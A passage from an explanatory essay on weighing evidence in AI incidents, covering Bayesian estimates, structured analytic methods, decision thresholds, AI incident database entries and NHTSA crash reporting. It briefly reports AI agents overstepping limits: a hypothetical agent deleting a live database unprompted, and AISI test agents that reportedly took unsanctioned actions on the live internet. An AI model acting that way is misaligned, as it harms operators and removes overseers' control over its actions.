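Critics say that the numbers are invented. Nobody has counted how often guilty operators deny giving an order, so the 0.6 in the deletion case is a guess, and the 94% looks more precise than it is. The best defence is to check how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the conclusion. With a secure transcript, the agent is about 30 times as likely as the operator to have been responsible, so the estimates would have to be off by a combined factor of 30 before the operator became the more likely culprit. If the operator could have edited the transcript, a factor of 6 would be enough. An investigator who avoids numbers still has to judge whether a denial is strong evidence, but nobody else can see or test her assumptions.

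The choice of starting probabilities can matter just as much. Suppose another investigator knows that the operator had threatened to delete the database, and starts with 0.2 for the agent, 0.7 for the operator and 0.1 for an intruder. The same evidence leads to different conclusions:

| Probability that the agent acted unprompted | Secure transcript | Transcript the operator could have edited |
|---|---|---|
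| First investigator's starting probabilities | 94% | 83% |
| Second investigator's starting probabilities | 82% | 55% |

Both should publish this range, not just their preferred figure. Haenni and Hartmann show that Dempster-Shafer theory can work without starting probabilities. In their approach, the vendor's admission from the earlier example (*r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.05) would give a support of 95% and a possibility of 100%. This avoids an argument over the starting probability, but it would also leave out the operator's threat.

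The true explanation of an AI failure may be one that investigators haven't considered. Fioretti (2023) argues in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* that probability theory can cover only the possibilities a person has already thought of, but that an extended version of Dempster-Shafer theory can express the fear that there are others.

In the deletion case, the agent might have tried to delete a test database, and a fault in the software connecting the agent to the server might have sent the command to the live one. All four pieces of evidence would be just as probable as if the agent had chosen to delete the live database. Suppose the first investigator should have divided her initial 0.5 into 0.3 for the agent's choice and 0.2 for the software fault. With a secure transcript, the final probabilities would be 57% and 38%. Her original answer of 94% would have combined the two causes.

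She could set aside some probability for "something else", but she would have no good way to estimate how likely the evidence is under an explanation she cannot describe. Fioretti's approach would let her record her doubt but would not help her decide what to look for. She would do better to ask engineers who know the system how else the deletion could have happened, and then look for evidence that distinguishes between the explanations.

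Courts have their own reasons to be cautious about probability. In *R v Adams* (1996), England's Court of Appeal objected to teaching jurors to use Bayes' theorem because it expected them to weigh evidence by common sense rather than by formula. Experts have also made serious mistakes. At the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons, an expert squared the chance of one cot death to get the chance of two, wrongly assuming that deaths in the same family are independent.

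Even a correctly calculated high probability may not be enough to justify blaming someone. Suppose 1,000 people attend a concert but only ten bought tickets. Each person has a 99% probability of having entered without paying, but it would seem wrong to convict one of them on that basis alone. *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017) suggests that such an accusation falls short of a good account because it leaves obvious questions unanswered, does not explain the evidence it relies on, and might not survive further evidence. Outside a thought experiment, an investigator can usually look for further evidence, such as a ticket stub.

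An investigator can still use probability to plan her work and test her conclusions. In court, she can explain how strongly each piece of evidence favours one account over another, and leave the starting probabilities and the verdict to the judge or jury.

### Experiments on structured judgement

Intelligence agencies face the same problem and often teach a method without explicit probabilities. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed, an analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, adds up only the inconsistencies, and prefers the hypothesis with the lowest total.

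The method is meant to stop people from looking only for evidence that supports a favourite theory, but it discards useful information. A hypothesis that is strongly supported by four pieces of evidence and strongly inconsistent with a fifth would rank below one with no support and a single mild inconsistency.

In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts had to decide which of four tribes a man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in each. Half had just learned Heuer's method and had to use it. Their probabilities for the four tribes, which should have totalled 100%, added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% for the other analysts. The method's users were also slightly less accurate. Either difference could be due to chance, but the experiment produced no evidence that the method improved probability judgements.

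Dhami et al. (2019) examined how the same analysts had worked. They note that the method can depart from Bayes' theorem when the hypotheses start with very unequal probabilities, as they did here. Most of the analysts told to count only inconsistencies did not do so.

The method did make its users much better at recognising which characteristics were informative. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the true usefulness of each characteristic, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

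*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports a more realistic test with 227 Canadian graduates, who judged six cases with vague evidence and informants of varying quality. Users of the method did no better than the control group on any of several consistency tests. They also tended to treat evidence as favouring one hypothesis when it fitted both equally well. The participants were not professional analysts, and the experiment measured the consistency of their judgements, not their accuracy.

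In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, users of the method treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, which is the most worrying result for incident investigators. Making the overlap more obvious made this mistake more common. The table gives each piece of evidence its own row, which may encourage people to count it separately.

Simple corrections worked better. Rescaling the 50 analysts' probabilities to total 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging all 50 rescaled answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from avoiding extreme mistakes. But averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from real analysts.

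Agencies also grade their sources. The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War, rates the source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number. Before participants judged the cases, Karvetski and Mandel asked them what probability each grade meant to them. They then changed their minds less than their own probabilities required, so a grade does not ensure that people give a source the weight they think it deserves.

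In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), 74 analysts and 175 other people rated graded information for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness. Information can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a vendor's routine denial may be accurate but not very informative, because the vendor would have issued it whether or not it was true. Two other studies suggest that analysts with a lot of information to consider are less likely to revise a judgement after learning more about a source's reliability. However, the study with more information also used a more detailed grading scale, so the cause is uncertain.

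An investigator can organise the evidence in a table and grade each source to record her doubts about it. She should then estimate how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, group the pieces that share an origin, and check that her final probabilities for the hypotheses total 100%. Two colleagues who have not seen her figures should make their own estimates.

### How sure an investigator has to be

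The probability that justifies a decision depends on the cost of getting it wrong. Suppose acting on a false hypothesis costs *F*, and failing to act on a true one costs *M*. If the hypothesis has probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The costs below are invented, but they show how far the required probability can vary after the deletion of the database:

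| Decision | Hypothesis that would justify it | *F* to *M* | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all access keys | An intruder was responsible | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Fix the agent so that it needs approval to delete data | The agent acted unprompted | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Recall the agent from all customers | The agent acted unprompted | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Fine the vendor | The agent acted unprompted | 2 to 1 | 67% |
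| Convict the operator | The operator ordered it | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The figure for a conviction reflects the old saying that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Courts do not define "beyond reasonable doubt" as a number. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% and to treating both kinds of error as equally bad.

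If the operator could have edited the transcript, the first investigator's probabilities were 83% for the agent, 14% for the operator and 2% for an intruder. The company should require approval for deletions. It should also replace the keys, because this takes little effort, even though an intruder is unlikely. On these figures, the vendor should recall the agent and a regulator could fine the vendor, provided it had also breached a duty, but a court should not convict the operator.

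The second investigator, who put the agent's probability at 55%, would agree about the approval requirement and the recall but not about the fine. So they need to settle their disagreement about the starting probabilities only if somebody is considering a fine.

The possible software fault affects the regulator's and the engineer's decisions differently. If the vendor supplied the software, a regulator could add the probability of the fault to the probability that the agent acted unprompted, because the vendor might be responsible for either. An engineer could not add them, because requiring the agent to get approval might not help if the software then sent an approved command to the wrong database.

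New evidence can also raise a hypothesis above a threshold it once seemed unlikely to reach. Suppose the investigator finds a backup of the transcript on a server that the operator could not change, and it contains his order to delete. She estimates the probability of finding such a backup at 0.8 if he ordered the deletion, 0.001 if the agent acted unprompted and 0.01 if an intruder was responsible. The probability that the operator ordered the deletion rises from 14% to 99%.

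## How incident databases handle disputed accounts

An investigator can revise her probabilities the day she finds new evidence, but most people will never see her figures. They will look up the incident in a public database, where an editor may have written the entry from the first week's news.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how its editors turn a press report into a published record. Their guiding principle is to record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

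### From news report to published record

Someone submits a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and an editor stores its text unaltered as a "report". The editor then searches for an existing entry about the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the report to it, even if the report is a lawsuit or a regulator's finding from years later. Otherwise, the editor creates a new entry, called an incident ID, and writes a title and a short description.

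To qualify, an event has to involve an identifiable AI system and some harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. The AI also has to be a necessary cause, but it need not be the main one. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a company leaks staff data it collected for an AI project, and the fault lies in its ordinary access controls, the event fails this "but-for" test.

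Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. If the robot detects the fault and stops itself, the event usually does not count.

Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" while a claim rests on a news report or a pending lawsuit, and state it directly once a court or regulator has formally found a violation. If a case settles without an admission, the claim remains an allegation. Editors also tag the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. They are not allowed to guess the developer from a system's style or market share.

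If later reporting undermines a central claim, editors should revise the entry to reflect the uncertainty. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, they may have to reclassify or remove the entry.

### Entry 1633

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* covers AISI's tests of July 2026. According to its title, the agents "Reportedly Took Unsanctioned Actions on the Live Internet". The description repeats AISI's count of the actions and its finding of no real-world harm. The event can still qualify as near harm because a maintainer, rather than a safeguard in the agent, rejected the malicious code.

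The editor tagged OpenAI and Anthropic as developers, AISI as a deployer, and software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as affected parties. The affected-parties field covers both harmed and nearly harmed parties, but the page displays it as an allegation that the system "harmed" them. A researcher who counts harmed groups from the tags would get a different answer from one who reads the description.

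The entry has four reports: AISI's own and articles from Reuters, the Washington Post and Transformer. The articles rely largely on AISI's disclosure, so the four are not independent. An editor's note links to the most direct source, the full technical report. The entry dates the incident to 26 July, although the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July.

### Ambiguities that keep coming back

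In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, several of the database's editors (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies for classifying them. They found four recurring problems that make their work difficult.

It can be hard to date the start and end of an incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to contribute, and hard to decide when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care.

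One product can fail thousands of people in the same way. The database can group these cases as "variants" of a known incident if the system is the same and the causes and harms are similar.

YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. The harm to society, if there was any, may not be visible in any single viewer.

Editors work from public sources, which often lack technical details. Even the developer may not have them if the logs are gone. The but-for test is also hard to apply because it requires knowing what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe.

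The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy offers the most useful remedy for disputed incidents. Annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", copy the passage they relied on and give their reasons. When a new finding appears, another editor can upgrade or downgrade the cause without starting again. The other taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible from intangible harm. Repeatedly refining its definitions reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it.

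These remedies covered only part of the database. Annotators had applied the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy to 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total, and the Georgetown taxonomy to 214. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the core editing method does not explicitly deal with uncertainty. They identified the four problems by judgement and did not measure how often each occurs.

### The Spring crash after the federal finding

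The police and Tesla disagreed about whether anyone was driving the car that crashed in Spring, Texas. In February 2023 the NTSB concluded that the owner was driving, with both Autosteer and the cruise control off.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 337* contradicts that finding. It is titled "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People" (ACC is adaptive cruise control). The wording probably comes from a remark that Tesla vice president Lars Moravy made on a call with investors. Electrek's *Tesla releases more details about fatal crash in Texas* (2021) quotes him as saying that Tesla had done a study with the authorities, and that the cruise control "only accelerated to 30 mph" in the distance before the crash. Electrek took this as a description of the fatal drive.

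Moravy was more likely describing the test of a similar car on the same road. Electrek later reported that this car also reached only about 30 mph under cruise control.

All nine reports attached to the AI Incident Database entry date from 2021. They include The Verge's *Tesla claims someone was in the driver’s seat in deadly Texas crash* (2021), so a reader who looks past the entry's title can find both the police claim and Tesla's reply. The NTSB's final report is not among the nine. In mid-November 2026, more than three and a half years after that report, the entry still had the same title and the same nine reports.

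The mistake also affected the entry's classification. Software labelled the incident "Overreliance and unsafe use", which implies that the driver trusted the car too much, whereas the NTSB blamed speed and impairment. Anyone who uses the label to count deaths from overreliance will include two that investigators did not attribute to it.

Under the current guide, an editor should attach the NTSB's report and then reclassify or remove the entry. Deleting the page would leave people who follow an old citation with no explanation. It would be better to keep the page, mark the claim as refuted and exclude the entry from counts.

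### A conviction that never happened

ShotSpotter uses microphones and AI to detect gunfire and alert the police. In Chicago, police and prosecutors used its data when they charged Michael Williams with murdering a man inside his car in 2020. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 255*, under the title "Unreliable ShotSpotter Audio Previously Used to Convict Chicago Man in Murder Case".

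No court convicted him. Engadget's *Lawsuit accuses Chicago authorities of misusing gunshot detection system* (2022) reports that he spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors asked a judge to dismiss the case for insufficient evidence. The entry's description mentions the dismissal, so an editor could correct the entry's title without further research.

A separate dispute concerns whether ShotSpotter altered its evidence. Vice reported in 2021 that police had asked the company to change alerts, and implied that in Williams's case the location had moved by more than a mile. According to IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations*, the company replied that the coordinates had moved only about 23 metres, and that the street address looked different because a large park has a single address.

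This is better than a bare denial because anyone with both sets of coordinates can measure the distance. But it addresses only the charge about location, not whether the company had good reason to classify the sound as a gunshot. A judge dismissed ShotSpotter's defamation suit against Vice, but courts can dismiss such suits on legal grounds, so the ruling alone does not prove that Vice was right.

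*Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* reports the company's statement that its human reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time. If reviewers overruled the software in up to a tenth of cases, a changed classification is weak evidence of tampering. Human review also complicates the but-for test, because the police may have acted on a reviewer's judgement rather than the software's. The automatic classification of entry 255 nevertheless gives "AI" as the main cause.

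### An autonomous drone, remotely used

A 2021 United Nations report described a 2020 attack in Libya in which forces allied with the Tripoli government used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating soldiers. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* quotes the UN report's statement that the drones could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". News outlets reported that a drone might have attacked people without human control.

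Specialists were more cautious. In an article attached to the AI Incident Database entry, Jack McDonald of King's College London points out that the UN report did not make clear whether the drone was operating autonomously or manually. The analyst Ulrike Franke questioned whether the drone had caused any casualties. A drone's ability to attack without a data link does not show that it did so in this case, and the attached reports contain no evidence that settles the matter.

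The AI Incident Database titles its entry "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers". The title sensibly avoids stating that anyone died, but "remotely used" suggests that a person was in control, which the sources do not establish either. The word "remotely" may come from the UN report's phrase "remotely engaged", which could simply mean that the drones attacked from a distance. The entry's automatic classification, however, gives AI as the main cause.

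The AI Incident Database listed four reports under this entry in March 2026. By 2 December it listed three, with no editor's note to explain the change. The missing report opened by quoting the UN's phrase, so its removal makes the title harder to interpret. There may have been a good reason for the removal, such as a broken link or a copyright request, which a one-line note could have explained.

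### When software writes the entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports. This is faster than human editing, but the software can lose the caveats in a story.

OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) covers a crash in Katy, Texas. The AI-generated summary says the car was "reportedly" on Autopilot and attributes this to the driver, but the title and the explanation for the label present it as fact. A driver facing blame for a death has a strong motive to say the software was responsible.

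The monitor's labels can also inflate the number of incidents. OECD's *AI-Enabled KARGU Drone Successfully Destroys Armored Target with Armor-Piercing Warhead* (2024) describes a weapons test that went as planned. The software labelled the test an AI incident, partly because it counted the destruction of armoured vehicles as harm to property.

OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) also bears on the dispute over Libya. It describes a secret 2024 test as the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. If that is right, the Libyan case remains unconfirmed. A researcher who combined the two databases without reading the entries could date the first such killing to either 2020 or 2024.

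### Why the mistakes survive

A long list of reports can make a weak claim look well supported. At least five of the nine reports on ShotSpotter cover the same 2022 lawsuit. Insurance Journal's article opens almost word for word like the Associated Press's, and the broadcaster WFMZ repeats CBS's text. Such copies add almost nothing to the original. Under the guide, editors should avoid rewrites that contain no new reporting, but the page still displays a count of nine.

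Sometimes every report of an incident comes from one remark. In 2023, news spread that a US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traced the story to a write-up of a colonel's talk at a conference in Britain. The colonel then described it as a hypothetical thought experiment. The guide excludes thought experiments, however many outlets repeat them, but an editor working on the first day would have seen only reports of a simulation.

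Corrections also attract less attention than the original story, and an editor may not hear of them. When editors write an entry about a crash that a federal agency is investigating, they could set a date to check for the agency's finding, since one is likely to follow.

### A scheme that compels companies to report

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order, so it does not have to rely on news coverage to learn of them. The order covers automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves, and "Level 2" assistance systems such as Autopilot, which a driver has to supervise. NHTSA says its earlier sources of timely crash notifications were limited and inconsistent between manufacturers.

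The order bases reporting on timing rather than cause. According to NHTSA, a company must report a sufficiently serious crash if the automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it. A car at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time. A person may have been driving at the moment of impact, or another motorist may have been at fault. The timing test captures crashes in which the software hands over control just before impact, but it also means the reports can't be used to count crashes that automation caused.

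NHTSA relaxed the rules from 16 June 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the new version dropped a one-day deadline. A list of the changes from NHTSA shows how they affect the evidence:

| Rule since June 2025 | Consequence for someone using the data |
|---|---|
| Companies report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly | Companies have longer to check their facts, but outsiders learn of a crash later |
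| Minor crashes of automated vehicles fall outside the order if the damage is below a threshold | Counts fall even if driving is no safer |
| A second company need not report the same crash unless it has different information | There are fewer duplicates, but also fewer second accounts to compare |
| Companies need not update a report at set intervals if they have nothing new | An unchanged report may be final or neglected |
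| Companies with no crashes need not file a monthly report | Silence may mean no crashes or a failure to report |

The damage threshold is $1,000, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). Suppose a company has 100 reportable crashes a year under the old rules, and 30 of them fall below the threshold. Under the new rules, its count would drop to 70 the following year, and a careless reader might credit better software. Comparisons of crash counts before and after June 2025 need to exclude crashes below the threshold from both periods.

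The end of mandatory monthly reports of no crashes matters more for enforcement, because a company that hid a crash under the old rules had to falsely report that it had none, and now it can file nothing. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the survival of the scheme but objected that the changes did not meaningfully address underreporting. A company may also fail to report a crash because it never learned of it, as when a damaged antenna prevents the car from uploading data.

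In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years, with modifications. Mandatory reporting avoids some of the bias of press coverage, but most of the facts still come from the companies it is meant to check.

### What disputed entries do to statistics

Atherton and McGregor warn against using counts of incidents as safety rates. Well-known companies and English-language news are likely to be overrepresented, and a company with more products has more chances to appear. Totals also depend on whether incidents or actions are counted. Entry 1633 adds one incident each to the totals for Anthropic and OpenAI, although Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

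An invented comparison of two carmakers shows how disputes affect the result. Each entry concerns a crash in which a driver-assistance system was allegedly on:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the database | 40 | 10 |
| Investigators found the system was on | 12 | 6 |
| Investigators found it was off | 8 | 0 |
| Nobody has settled the question | 20 | 4 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 4 billion | 0.5 billion |
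| Crashes per billion miles | 3 to 8 | 12 to 20 |

Company B has the higher rate however the disputes turn out, even though Company A's raw count is four times as high, so a researcher can compare the companies without resolving any of the disputes. The last row excludes the refuted entries and gives a range. The lower end counts only the confirmed crashes, and the upper end adds all the unsettled ones.

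The comparison still assumes that the database contains the same share of each company's crashes. If it contained all of B's but only a quarter of A's, A's true range would be 12 to 32 and the ranking would be uncertain. Mileage is often the hardest figure to obtain, because incident lists do not include it.

Corrections can distort trends as well. Suppose a database gains 50 such entries every year, investigators refute ten of each year's entries two years later, and editors remove those at once. At the end of 2026, the database would show 40 crashes for 2024 and 50 each for 2025 and 2026, a 25% rise even though the actual yearly number had not changed. If the editors never removed anything, the trend would be flat, but every year's total would be 25% too high. Researchers can avoid the false rise by comparing totals recorded the same length of time after each year ended, such as 12 months.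 This requires dated copies of the database.
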